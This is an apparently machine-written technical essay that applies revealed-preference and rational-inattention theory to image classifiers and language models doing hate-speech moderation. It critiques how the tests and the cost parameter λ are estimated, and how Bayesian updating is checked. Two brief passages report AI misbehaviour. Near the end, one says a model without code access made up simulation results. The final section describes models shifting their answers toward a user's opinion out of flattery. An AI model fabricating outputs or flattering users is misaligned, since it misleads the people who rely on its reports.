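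| 2 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

With the reconstructed utilities, exchanging attention would lower the net payoff by 0.02 in each environment, so the data pass the test. This is because the utility gap between right and wrong answers is 1.2 in the one-point environment and 0.8 in the two-point environment, the reverse of the order in the prompt. The solver's solution therefore accounts for the lower accuracy in the two-point environment with a weaker preference for right answers there.

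The same can happen with any behaviour. If a model labels 90% of hateful posts acceptable and 90% of acceptable posts hateful, the construction gives it a utility that rewards wrong labels. A program that labels every post by rolling a die also passes.

Adding environments does not make this version of the test any stricter. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy expect the test to become demanding once there are several agents, and Jain and Krishnamurthy suggest that the method is most useful with tens of environments. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy point out that a single agent passes trivially, and compare this to drawing a line through one point. But each new environment comes with its own utility function, which is like allowing a new line for every point. In the six-level task, an environment adds 30 independent frequencies to the data and 37 unknowns to the model.

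Both papers mention that trivial utilities, such as zero for everything, satisfy the inequalities. Ruling these out is not enough, because the construction uses nontrivial utilities. They lie between −1 and 1, so adding 2 and then dividing by 3 puts them between 1/3 and 1, within the limits that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy impose. Dividing the costs by 3 as well preserves every inequality.

### What the margins measure

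The max-margin approach may not solve this problem, although it is meant to measure by how much the data pass. Jain and Krishnamurthy say that they maximise the margins, but their printed program minimises them. Because the margins only have to be positive, the program can keep moving them closer to zero without ever reaching a minimum. The journal version has the same instruction, but it is probably a misprint, because the earlier paper on image classifiers maximises the margins.

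Changing the word would not be enough to fix the program. Multiplying all the utilities and costs by 1,000 preserves every inequality and makes every margin 1,000 times larger. In the example above, the NIAC margin would rise from 0.02 to 20. The printed program sets no limit on the utilities, so it has no largest margin. For the sparsest solution, Jain and Krishnamurthy advise choosing the largest margins that still leave a solution, but these don't exist either, because any positive margins that work can be scaled up.

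Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy limit utilities to values above 0 and up to 1, and divide the margin by the average squared size of the utility functions. Halving all utilities and costs halves the margin but quarters the squared size, which doubles the ratio. As printed, this measure can therefore grow without limit as the utilities shrink. Dividing by the unsquared size or holding the size fixed would make it independent of scale, and they do hold the size fixed in their program for the sparsest solution. Their results are finite, so their computation must have fixed the scale somehow.

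Even a properly scaled margin would not show that a classifier pursues a sensible goal. The inequalities treat all answers alike, so renaming the answers leaves every margin unchanged. A classifier that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would have the same margin as one that labeled them correctly. A positive margin requires the answers to have different revealed posteriors, but sampling error alone can produce these differences. The die's answers carry no information, yet in a sample of 200 their posteriors will almost certainly differ a little.

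Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy computed margins for five types of image classifier trained on ten kinds of pictures. For each type and each of three training schedules, they compared 20 networks that differed only in how long they had trained, from 10 to 200 passes through the data. They report that all of them passed "by a large margin", with margins between 0.003 and 0.015. Their benchmark is a classifier that answers uniformly at random and scores zero. Comparison with it shows that the networks' answers carry information about the pictures, but their accuracy would show this more directly.

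### Restrictions that give the test content

Caplin and Dean's original theorem assumes that the utilities are known, which makes it possible for data to fail the test. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy drop this assumption and present the result as a generalisation. A researcher with a built agent can easily restore the assumption, because the engine's utility function is in the code. The researcher could raise the penalty for a miss from one point to nine, change nothing else, and test the choices against those numbers. For a language model alone, the payoffs in the prompt can serve as the known utilities, if the model acts on them.

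Another possibility is to require one utility function in all environments, as the consumer version of the theory does. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy states the condition for shoppers who have a single utility function for all their purchases, which must increase with the amount of each good. Without the second requirement, indifference between all baskets could explain any purchases.

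Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also tested whether one utility function could fit all 20 networks. The margins were about 20 times smaller, which they attribute to the stricter test. The test is stricter about actions because the same utility function must make every network's answers optimal. Suppose the posts a model flagged were mostly hateful in one environment and mostly acceptable in another, while the reverse was true of the posts it passed. Only complete indifference between the two answers could explain its choices in both environments.

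The part of the test that concerns attention still can't fail, though, because this version gives each environment its own weight on the cost of information. Let $U_i$ be the expected utility that the agent earned in environment $i$, before costs. Since all utilities are positive, one can set the cost of its attention to $U_i^2$ and the weight to $1/(2U_i)$. Using environment $j$'s attention in environment $i$ would then give a net payoff of

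$$U_j-\frac{U_j^2}{2U_i}=\frac{U_i}{2}-\frac{(U_j-U_i)^2}{2U_i},$$

which is highest when $j=i$. Whatever the accuracies are, each environment's own attention comes out as the best choice. Removing the weights would not help if the payoffs were the same everywhere, since differences in cost could then simply match the differences in expected utility.

The environments therefore have to differ in a known way while the underlying utility stays the same. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) achieves this by attaching utility to outcomes, or "prizes". The researcher knows which outcome each answer produces in each state, but not how much the agent values it. The paper's example can be recast as content moderation, with half of all posts hateful. In the first environment, the model can flag or pass a post, and it is right 80% of the time. In the second, it can also refer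 the post to a human. It then flags 25% of posts, all of them hateful, and passes another 25%, of which 80% are acceptable. It refers the remaining half, of which 60% are acceptable.

A right label has a utility of 1, a wrong label 0 and a referral an unknown value $v$. Passing all the referred posts would have been right 60% of the time, so $v$ must be at least 0.6. When it could have referred posts, the model passed posts that were acceptable 80% of the time, so $v$ can't exceed 0.8. The choices also limit how much the cost of attention can differ between the two environments. With only two answers available, the second environment's information would give 75% accuracy, compared with 80% for the first's, so attention in the first can cost at most 0.05 more. With three answers available, the second environment's information gives an expected utility of $0.45+0.5v$ and the first's would give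 0.8, so the difference in cost must be at least $0.35-0.5v$. If $v$ is 0.7, the difference is between 0 and 0.05.

Caplin and colleagues show that the same data also fit an agent with free but limited attention if $v$ is at least 0.7. If $v$ is exactly 0.8, the data also fit an agent that receives identical signals in both environments. The choices therefore narrow down the utility but don't show whether attention is costly.

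This test can fail, unlike the version with free utilities. Suppose the model flagged 40% of posts, all of them hateful, passed the same 25% as before, and referred the remaining 35%, of which 86% were acceptable. The referrals would then require $v$ to be at least 0.86, but the passed posts would still require it to be at most 0.8, so no agent that preferred right labels to wrong ones could have made these choices.

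### Predicting choices in new environments

A model that fits any data can still be useful if it predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested this by training classifiers on pictures with 11 levels of noise, with variances from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. They reconstructed a utility function for each level and one cost function for all levels. To predict a network's behaviour at a variance of 1.05, they averaged the utilities for 1.0 and 1.1 and computed the choices that would maximise this average minus the cost. They trained networks at the ten intermediate levels and compared the networks' accuracy with the predictions.

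The average error was between 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on the type of network. The largest error for any kind of picture, averaged over the noise levels, was 5.9 points. This is the basis for the paper's claim that the model predicts performance with more than 94% accuracy.

This exercise is better evidence than the feasibility check because, unlike that check, it could have gone badly. But the new noise levels lay halfway between levels already observed, and accuracy probably changes little over such a short distance. A simple average of the neighbouring networks' accuracies might have done just as well, without any utilities or information-processing costs. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy dismiss interpolating the networks' weights as impractical, but do not compare their method with this average.

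A similar study of a language model could fit the utilities at penalties of one, three and nine points and predict the answers at five. Predicting the answers at 20 points, or with unequal numbers of hateful and acceptable posts, would be more convincing, because an average of past behaviour is less informative in those cases. The researcher would also need to fix a rule for how utility depends on the penalty before seeing the new answers, since they could otherwise explain any result by choosing a new utility.

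### Reading a reconstructed utility

The choices don't support some comparisons between recovered utilities. Suppose a researcher adds ten points to the utility of every answer to a level-5 text, right or wrong. The model can't change how many texts are level 5, so this gives it no reason to answer or read differently, and every inequality holds with the same margin. The choices therefore can't support Jain and Krishnamurthy's inference, from their first example, that an agent puts the most value on labelling level 5 correctly. Nor can they show that an answer has a similar utility for good and bad products. Both comparisons depend on which of the many solutions the solver returned.

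Choices can limit how large the gap in utility between a right and a wrong answer in the same state could be, but the limits are often wide. In Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's version with a single utility function, the sparsest solution gave wrong answers a utility of zero, so the utility of a right answer equals this gap. For one type of network, VGG16, the utility was 170.69 for trucks and 1.43 for ships, and they concluded that the network gives trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. With a slightly different training schedule, the same type of network had a utility of 11.90 for trucks and 145.99 for ships, about 12 times as much for ships. With a third schedule, the two were nearly equal. The schedules differed only in how quickly training slowed down, which is unlikely to change a network's priorities so much.

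The more accurate a classifier is, the less its choices limit these ratios. If 90% of the pictures it calls trucks are trucks and 1% are ships, "truck" is a better answer than "ship" for those pictures unless correctly labeling a ship is worth more than 90 times as much as correctly labeling a truck. A classifier that never confused the two would be consistent with any ratio.

A range is therefore more informative than a single solution. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy similarly calls point estimates of a consumer's utility "not useful" and prefers sets. Jain and Krishnamurthy suggest using recovered utilities to decide how much to pay outside companies' agents for accurate answers, but a payment rule based on one arbitrary solution could be far from what the agents respond to.

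For two labels, the range is easy to compute. In the earlier moderation table, under the one-point penalty, the model passed 500 posts, of which 100 were hateful, and flagged 500, of which 100 were acceptable. If it was maximising expected utility and gave right answers higher utility than wrong ones, it must have weighted a miss between a quarter and four times as heavily as a false alarm. Under the nine-point penalty, it passed 40 hateful and 300 acceptable posts and flagged 460 hateful and 200 acceptable ones, so the ratio must lie between 0.43 and 7.5. Sampling error could stretch the upper limit to the prompt's ratio of nine. But the two ranges overlap from 0.43 to 4, so a model that weighted both errors equally under both penalties could have made all of these choices.

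## Estimating a language model's unit cost of information

NIAS and NIAC allow any cost of information, so choices that satisfy them only place the cost within a range. To get a single number, a researcher has to assume a functional form for the cost. Researchers usually assume that each nat of mutual information costs λ points. Any accuracy above chance can then be converted into a value of λ, whether or not the model actually faces such a cost.

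### From accuracy to λ

Suppose half of all posts are hateful, a right label earns *r* points and a wrong one earns nothing, and the model is equally accurate on both kinds of post. At accuracy *p*, its answers carry ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) nats. A model with a mutual-information cost chooses *p* to maximise

$$rp-\lambda\bigl[\ln 2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

Each small increase in accuracy earns *r* per unit and costs λ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) per unit. At the best accuracy the two are equal, so

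$$p=\frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{1+e^{r/\lambda}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)}.$$

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved the problem for any prior and any number of actions. If the model gives answer *a* slightly more often in state ω, it gains *u*(*a*, ω) and pays λ ln[*P*(*a* | ω)/*P*(*a*)], where *P*(*a*) is how often it gives that answer overall. The gain minus the payment must be the same for every answer the model uses in that state, or it could do better by giving one answer more often and another less. Rearranging this condition gives the choice rule:

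$$P(a\mid\omega)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,\omega)/\lambda}}.$$

The overall frequencies *P*(*a*) are part of the solution. A computer can find them by starting with equal frequencies, applying the rule, averaging the results over the prior to get new frequencies, and repeating until they stop changing.

In the balanced case every *P*(*a*) is equal and the rule reduces to the plain logit formula, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether errors come from an information cost or from random slips. Matějka and McKay point out that the two differ when an option is duplicated, which an experimenter could use to separate them. Suppose the prompt offers "acceptable", "hateful" and "hate speech", and the last two always earn the same reward. Under plain logit noise each label has its own chance of selection, so a model that flagged 25% of acceptable posts with two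 labels would now flag 40%. An agent with a mutual-information cost would ignore the duplicate and still flag 25%.

The two accounts also make different predictions when the prior changes. At 75% accuracy and one point per right answer, λ is 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. When between 25% and 75% of posts are hateful, an agent with this λ flags a post when its posterior probability that the post is hateful is 0.75, and passes it when that probability is 0.25. If only 10% of posts are hateful, the agent gathers no information and passes every post, because evidence strong enough to change its answer would cost more than the points it could expect to gain.

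### What a second reward level adds

Choices observed at a single reward level determine only the ratio *r*/λ, because multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect on choices as dividing λ by it. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore have different costs, if the model with the higher cost also valued each point more.

A second reward level allows a test, because doubling the reward should square the odds of a right answer. A model with 75% accuracy at one point (odds of 3 to 1) should reach 90% at two points (9 to 1). A small experiment can check this prediction. With 200 posts at each reward, a model that stayed at 75% would miss it by about three standard errors.

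If a model is right 90% of the time whether a right answer earns one point or ten, the formula gives a λ of 0.46 at one point and 4.6 at ten, so no constant λ fits. A fixed capacity would produce this tenfold increase. Matějka and McKay explain that for an agent with a fixed capacity, λ in the choice rule is a shadow cost, the utility that one more nat of information would bring. The shadow cost rises with the reward even though processing information doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility. So a λ estimated at a single reward level doesn't show that information has a cost.

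People fail this test by a wide margin. Lecture slides from Columbia University apply it to the ball-counting experiment, in which a right answer earned a 5, 40, 70 or 95% chance of a prize. Accuracy at the lowest reward determines λ, which then predicts accuracy at the other three. People were about 67% accurate at the lowest reward, so λ is 7 percentage points of winning chance per nat, which predicts 99.7% accuracy at the 40% reward. People reached about 71%. When λ is calculated separately for each reward, it rises from 7 at the 5% reward to 45 at the 40% reward and 86 at the 95% reward. In the published version of their study, Dean and Neligh conclude that a cost linear in Shannon entropy can't describe how people respond to incentives.

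### Four models and eleven levels of noise

In *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, Zhao and Abdi (2026) estimated λ for four commercial language models: GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini-2.5 and Gemini-2.0. The models labelled social-media comments as hate speech or not. To create different environments, Zhao and Abdi altered the text at eleven noise levels from 0 to 1. At a level of 0.3, for example, each word had a 30% chance of having letters shuffled, replaced, deleted or inserted. At each level, each model labelled 400 comments, half of them hateful.

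Noise reduced the models' accuracy and the information in their answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.5% on undamaged text to 59.5% at full noise, and the mutual information between label and answer fell from 0.34 to 0.05 nats.

To account for this, Zhao and Abdi added a hiding rate *q* to the theory, the probability that noise makes a hateful post look acceptable. At noise level *d*, they set

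$$q=\min(\alpha d^{\beta},\,1),$$

with α and β to be estimated. The model then applies the choice rule to the post as it looks after the damage. Let *s* be the probability that it passes a post that looks acceptable and *t* the probability that it flags one that looks hateful. Its accuracy on the true labels is

$$\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12\bigl[(1-q)\,t+q(1-s)\bigr],$$

where the last term covers hidden hateful posts that the model flags by mistake. The choice rule determines *s* and *t* from *r*/λ and from the share of posts that look acceptable, which is (1 + *q*)/2.

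Before estimating costs, the researchers checked NIAS. Since nobody can observe *q*, they tested the strictest version of the condition, which applies when *q* is 1. This version requires the model to flag hateful posts at least three times as often as acceptable ones. GPT-5.2 flagged them at least 4.8 times as often at every noise level, and the other three models showed no significant violation. The researchers did not test NIAC, which imposes no restriction when only the noise varies, so their finding that the models behave consistently with rational inattention rests on NIAS alone.

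They then fitted all four models together, with a separate *r*/λ for each model and shared values of α and β. The fit minimised the squared differences between 44 predicted accuracies and the observed ones. They set *r* to 1 to calculate λ from each ratio. Afterwards they repeated the exercise with 1,000 comments and three mixtures of damage: equal shares of the four alterations, mostly replaced letters, and mostly shuffled letters.

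| Estimate | 400 comments, equal mixture | 1,000 comments, equal mixture | 1,000 comments, mostly replaced | 1,000 comments, mostly shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, GPT-5.2 | 0.625 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 0.380 |
| λ, GPT-3.5 | 0.559 | 0.461 | 0.416 | 0.461 |
| λ, Gemini-2.5 | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.518 |
| λ, Gemini-2.0 | 0.850 | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0.589 |
| α | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.594 | 0.295 |
| β | 1.042 | 2.606 | 3.060 | 2.318 |

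### The case for the measure

The main argument for λ is its stability in the last three columns. Changing the mixture of damage moved each model's λ by at most about 16%, while the largest α was twice the smallest. Zhao and Abdi infer that λ describes the model and that α and β describe the noise. If so, a platform whose moderation became less accurate could tell whether users had changed how they disguise their posts or the model had changed. In both samples, the OpenAI models had lower values of λ than the Google models.

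The method is also cheap because it needs only labels, whereas asking a model to explain each decision means paying for the extra text. In the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Content Moderation Takes a Lesson from Economics* (2026), Zhao calls the theory a simple tool for understanding how language models make decisions and suggests that it could help platforms decide when a person should review a post. Zhao and Abdi also propose using the fitted curves to forecast accuracy at untested noise levels. These forecasts require only that the curves fit, whether or not λ is a real cost.

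### What λ measured in this study

The reward never varied, so the data can't show whether λ stays constant when the stakes change, which is the prediction that distinguishes a cost from a fixed capacity. With *r* set to 1 and no noise, λ equals 1/ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is accuracy, so a λ of 0.5 means 88% accuracy on clean text and a λ of 0.6 means 84%. Ranking models by λ is therefore much the same as ranking them by accuracy, and calling λ a "cost" adds a claim about the cause of a model's accuracy that its answers don't support.

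The split between cost and noise is also largely an assumption. Zhao and Abdi hold λ constant across noise levels, so *q* accounts for the whole decline in accuracy. One could equally assume that noise hides no information but makes the text harder to read, which raises λ. GPT-5.2's λ would then be 0.49 without noise, 0.62 at a noise level of 0.5 and 2.6 at full noise, and the formula would match its accuracy exactly.

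The stability of λ across mixtures of damage is less impressive for a related reason. Without noise, *q* is zero, so the predicted accuracy depends only on λ, and the comments are the same whatever the mixture. In the larger sample, the estimates of α and β imply that noise hides at most 2% of hateful posts at each of the four lowest noise levels. The mixture therefore hardly matters for more than a third of the data, which keeps the estimate of λ from changing much.

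A better check is to compare the two samples that used the same mixture. The noise was the same and only the comments differed, yet β rose from 1.04 to 2.61, more than it varied between mixtures. GPT-5.2's λ fell by 45%, from 0.625 to 0.345, which reversed its ranking with GPT-3.5. Its implied accuracy on clean text rose from 83% to 95%. The standard error of an 83% accuracy on 400 posts is 1.9 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole change.

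For the smaller sample, Zhao and Abdi report close agreement between their curves and the data, but their printed estimates for GPT-5.2 imply accuracies that are 3 to 14 points too low at all eleven noise levels. Without noise, the implied accuracy is 83% and the observed accuracy is 88.5%. At a noise level of 0.5, the figures are 72% and 83.5%. Since GPT-5.2 has its own *r*/λ, a slightly higher value would have brought all eleven predictions closer to the data. The printed estimates therefore can't be the best fit to the printed accuracies. Perhaps the two tables come from different runs.

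Sharing α and β between models may not be reasonable either. It assumes that a misspelled slur is equally hard for all four models to read, but newer models may well read misspellings better. If so, that skill would show up as a lower estimate of λ.

Zhao and Abdi sent several comments in each prompt, which also complicates the estimate. They noticed that once a model had identified one hateful comment, it tended to label the others hateful too. To reduce the resulting errors, they grouped comments with the same true label, but then one obvious comment can reveal the label of the whole batch. Suppose a model that is right 75% of the time on single comments receives ten at once, infers that they all share a label, and gives all ten the label it would have given to most of them individually. It would be right 95% of the time, and its λ would drop from 0.91 to 0.34, even though it was no better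 at judging individual comments. Batching may also make the NIAS tests look more precise than they are.

Finally, the theory assumes that the model knows how often noise hides hate. A rational reader that knew *q* would lean further towards "not hate speech" as noise increased, because fewer comments would look hateful. The prompt did not give *q*, though a model could tell from the misspellings that the text was damaged. Under this assumption, the estimates from the smaller sample imply that Gemini-2.0 should stop reading at full noise and label every comment "not hate speech".

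GPT-5.2's answers match one prediction of the theory. Since the posterior behind a flag should not change with the prior, the share of flagged comments that are hateful should hold steady or rise slightly as noise increases. From no noise to full noise, the share of hateful comments that GPT-5.2 flagged fell from 89% to 21%, and the share of acceptable comments it flagged fell from 12% to 2%. Between 83% and 91% of its flags were correct throughout. But a model that flags whatever hateful wording it can still recognise, and passes the rest, would produce the same pattern without weighing any costs.

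### Changing payoffs to identify λ

To separate λ from the difficulty of the text, the payoffs have to differ in a known way. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, show that λ equals a difference in payoffs divided by the resulting change in the log-odds of a choice. For a moderator that flags a share *h* of hateful posts and *f* of acceptable ones, with penalties *c*<sub>FN</sub> for a miss and *c*<sub>FP</sub> for a false alarm, this gives

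$$\lambda=\frac{c_{\text{FN}}+c_{\text{FP}}}{\ln\frac{h}{1-h}-\ln\frac{f}{1-f}}.$$

The formula holds even if the agent's prior is wrong and unknown to the researcher. The prior shifts the log-odds of flagging by the same amount for both kinds of post, so it cancels in the subtraction. This is useful for studying language models, whose priors may not match the share of hateful posts stated in a prompt.

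In the earlier moderation table, the model flagged 80% of hateful posts and 20% of acceptable ones when the penalty for a miss was one point, which gives a λ of 0.72. When the penalty was nine points, it flagged 92% and 40%, which gives a λ of 3.5. The choices therefore don't fit a constant λ, whatever the model's prior for the share of hateful posts. With a λ of 0.72 and the correct prior, it would have flagged nearly every hateful post and a third of the acceptable ones under the nine-point penalty.

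The nine-point environment alone would not have revealed this. Kristensen and Zhu show that once the payoffs and λ are known, choices can also reveal the agent's prior. Here, a λ of 3.5 and a belief that 13% of posts are hateful reproduce the 92% and 40% exactly. But two free parameters will often fit two observed rates, so the match is not evidence that the model held this belief or had this λ.

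Changing the payoffs identifies λ only if the model weights them as stated. A λ of 0.72 also fits the choices in both environments if the model treated the two penalties in the second as totaling about two points instead of ten. To rule this out, the researcher needs a separate measure of how much weight the model gives to a point.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* solves a similar problem for people by varying both the payoff and the cost of information. Its data come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for pay. Job postings there differ in pay and in how clearly they describe the work. The estimated cost of information was close to zero when a posting described both the task and the amount of work. These postings show how strongly workers respond to pay when they know what they are choosing, and comparing them with vaguer postings gives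 λ. The method requires that information be nearly free in some cases and that workers know how their own liking for such tasks varies.

The estimates imply that halving the cost of information would raise the average probability of taking a task from 2.6% to 8.9%, and that full information would raise it to 12.9%. The elasticity of that probability with respect to pay would fall from 0.29 to 0.07 with the halved cost and to 0.04 with full information. In this market, better-informed workers respond less to pay, so a researcher who saw only a weak response could not tell whether the cost of information was low or pay mattered little to workers.

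A prompt that states the probability that a post is hateful and asks only for a decision comes closest to giving a language model free information. Moon did this with trivia answers, and the small models ignored the stated threshold. If a model ignores the penalties for wrong decisions even when it is given the probability, varying those penalties in a reading task can't identify λ, the unit cost of information. If the model does respond to the penalties, the size of the response shows how much weight it gives to a point.

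The computation is simpler for a language model than for a population of people. The method in *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), a companion to the work of Kristensen and Zhu, re-solves the attention problem for every person each time it tries new parameter values, because people differ in ways the researcher can't see. A study of one language model with two labels and known payoffs can use the formulas above. The researcher finds the single λ that maximizes the likelihood of the answers across all rewards, then tests whether a separate λ for each reward fits significantly better. If it does, the cost isn't proportional to mutual information, or the stated points don't match the model's utility.

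### Costs that do not follow mutual information

The failure of a constant λ doesn't rule out costly attention, since mutual information is only one way to measure what an agent learned. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, describe a wider family of "posterior-separable" costs. If the agent reaches posterior γ with probability *Q*(γ) from a prior μ, the cost is

$$K=\sum_{\gamma}Q(\gamma)\,T(\gamma)-T(\mu),$$

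where *T* is any function that curves upwards, so that more certain beliefs cost more. Mutual information is the case in which *T* is λ times the negative of Shannon's entropy. Another option is Tsallis entropy, which replaces the logarithm with a power of the probabilities and can make accuracy respond less to rewards.

Mutual information has a property that Caplin and colleagues call invariance under compression, which means that choices depend only on the payoffs and their probabilities, not on the facts behind them. If catching an open slur and catching sarcastic abuse are worth the same, an agent with this cost catches both equally often. This is implausible for a language model, and a researcher can check it without varying the reward by comparing accuracy on the two kinds of post. A more flexible *T* can assign a higher cost to detecting sarcasm.

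Mutual information also ignores how similar the states are. On a six-level scale of hatefulness, telling level 0 from level 1 is presumably harder than telling it from level 5, but mutual information assigns both distinctions the same cost. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) recounts that Hébert and Woodford proposed neighbourhood-based costs, which are higher for distinguishing states that lie close together. When the states form a continuous scale, this approach leads to a cost based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply a signal changes with the state. The cost then depends on the order of the levels as well as their probabilities.

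Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, keeps the tractability of the standard theory but adds a parameter that controls how fast accuracy responds to rewards. (Ui also calls it α, but it has nothing to do with the noise parameter above.) At −1 the cost is mutual information. At 3, in the balanced two-label task, accuracy solves

$$\frac{1}{4(1-p)^2}-\frac{1}{4p^2}=\frac{2r}{\kappa},$$

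where κ sets the scale of the cost, as λ did before. The table shows how three models with 75% accuracy at one point would respond to higher rewards.

| Points for a right answer | Fixed capacity | Ui's cost at α = 3 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 75% | 92% | over 99.99% |

In the ball-counting data, Ui estimates the parameter at 3.18 when each person has their own cost scale. With a single scale for everyone, the estimate rises to about 24, which implies that people barely respond to rewards. This pooled estimate is misleading because some people are already accurate at the lowest reward and others remain inaccurate at the highest. Average accuracy therefore hardly changes with the reward, for reasons unrelated to the shape of the cost function.

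The same thing can happen with a single language model if posts differ in difficulty. Suppose the model is right on 99% of easy posts and 55% of hard ones, and follows the mutual-information rule exactly for each kind. If the two kinds are equally common, its average accuracy is 77%. Doubling the reward raises accuracy to almost 100% on the easy posts and 60% on the hard ones, for an average of 80%. A researcher who fitted one λ to the average would predict 92% and wrongly reject a mutual-information cost. Sorting posts by difficulty in advance and estimating λ separately for each group avoids this mistake.

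With enough reward levels, a researcher can recover the cost without assuming a formula for it. The reward at which an agent chooses a given accuracy equals the marginal cost at that accuracy, so the bounds from NIAC narrow to a curve of cost against accuracy when the rewards are closely spaced. A mutual-information cost gives one possible shape for that curve.

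## Checking whether language models update and act as Bayesians

Estimating λ requires assuming that the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then acts on them. Passing NIAS doesn't establish this, because it shows only that some Bayesian could have given the same answers. A filter that flags every post containing a word from a fixed list can pass, although it never computes a probability. More direct tests measure a model's beliefs before and after it sees evidence, and compare those beliefs with its actions.

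Suppose one post in five is hateful, and a certain phrase appears in 60% of hateful posts and 10% of acceptable ones. The phrase is six times as likely in a hateful post, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 4 by six. The new odds are 6 to 4, so the posterior probability that the post is hateful is 0.6. If a false alarm loses three points and a miss loses one, flagging a post with this phrase loses 1.2 points on average and passing it loses 0.6, so the model should pass it.

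A model that flags the post anyway may have updated incorrectly. If it ignored the prior, it would put the probability that the post is hateful at 6/7, or 0.86, which would justify flagging. Or the model may have correctly arrived at 0.6 and then chosen the wrong action. Both mistakes produce the same flag, but stating the prior more clearly could help only a model that had neglected it. If wrongly flagging a post and wrongly leaving one up each lost one point, flagging would be correct at either probability, so the answer would not reveal that the model had ignored the prior.

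### Updating on evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured updates in models that had learned only to continue text. In one example, the text ends with "My favourite author is", and the researchers read off the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". They then inserted a piece of evidence, such as a preference for social observers, and read off the probabilities again. Separately, they measured how likely the model found the evidence after each name. For two candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

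$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}.$$

The left side is the model's actual update, and the right side is the update implied by its own likelihoods. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, computed here over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and context.

The coefficient rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all models tested, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. The coefficient also rose significantly with scores on four of six standard benchmarks.

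But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that made every update half as large as it should be would still score 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of actual against required updates. The slope should be 1, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models they list. At a slope of 0.48, the phrase in the moderation example would raise the probability of a hateful post from 0.2 to only 0.37. If both errors are equally bad, the model would then pass a post that a Bayesian would flag. An observer might conclude that the model had not read the phrase, and infer a cost of information, when the model had read it but given it too little weight.

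Some of this under-updating may come from the measurement. The probability of a piece of evidence depends partly on how naturally its wording fits the sentence, which adds noise that flattens a fitted slope. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they found a lower slope for less likely evidence.

These models had to update in one step, without writing any reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared newer models with and without written reasoning on two tasks. In the first, a model chose among six experiments to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The prompt gave the prior and all the relevant probability distributions, so the researchers could compute the correct posterior. The second task was Twenty Questions with animals, which has no such distributions, so they checked the model's overall beliefs against its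 own judgements about each question and answer.

Without reasoning, all five open models tested did badly, ending with over 30 percentage points less probability on the truth than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout the protein task, and in Twenty Questions its updates stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula and called for simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it made up simulation results. With access to Python, it came close to the right posterior.

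Recent models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies the numbers. A model moderating posts rarely has those numbers, and must estimate how much more likely a phrase is in a hateful post than in other posts. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested updates based on models' own estimates, using forecasts of how conversations would end and judgements about morality and cultural norms. They asked each model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, and its posterior. If a model gives a prior of 0.2 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for the evidence, Bayes' rule implies a posterior of 0.6, whether or not those estimates are correct.

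To separate updating from flattery, Atwell and colleagues compared the effect of a user's opinion, which can be legitimate evidence, with that of the same opinion from an unnamed third party. Models shifted further towards the opinion when it came from the user. This extra shift significantly increased the error in most models that already updated too much, but it can reduce the error in a model that updates too little. For example, if the correct probability is 0.6 and the model would otherwise have stated 0.4, flattery that moves its answer to 0.55 makes it more accurate. A small error therefore doesn't prove that a model updates soundly.

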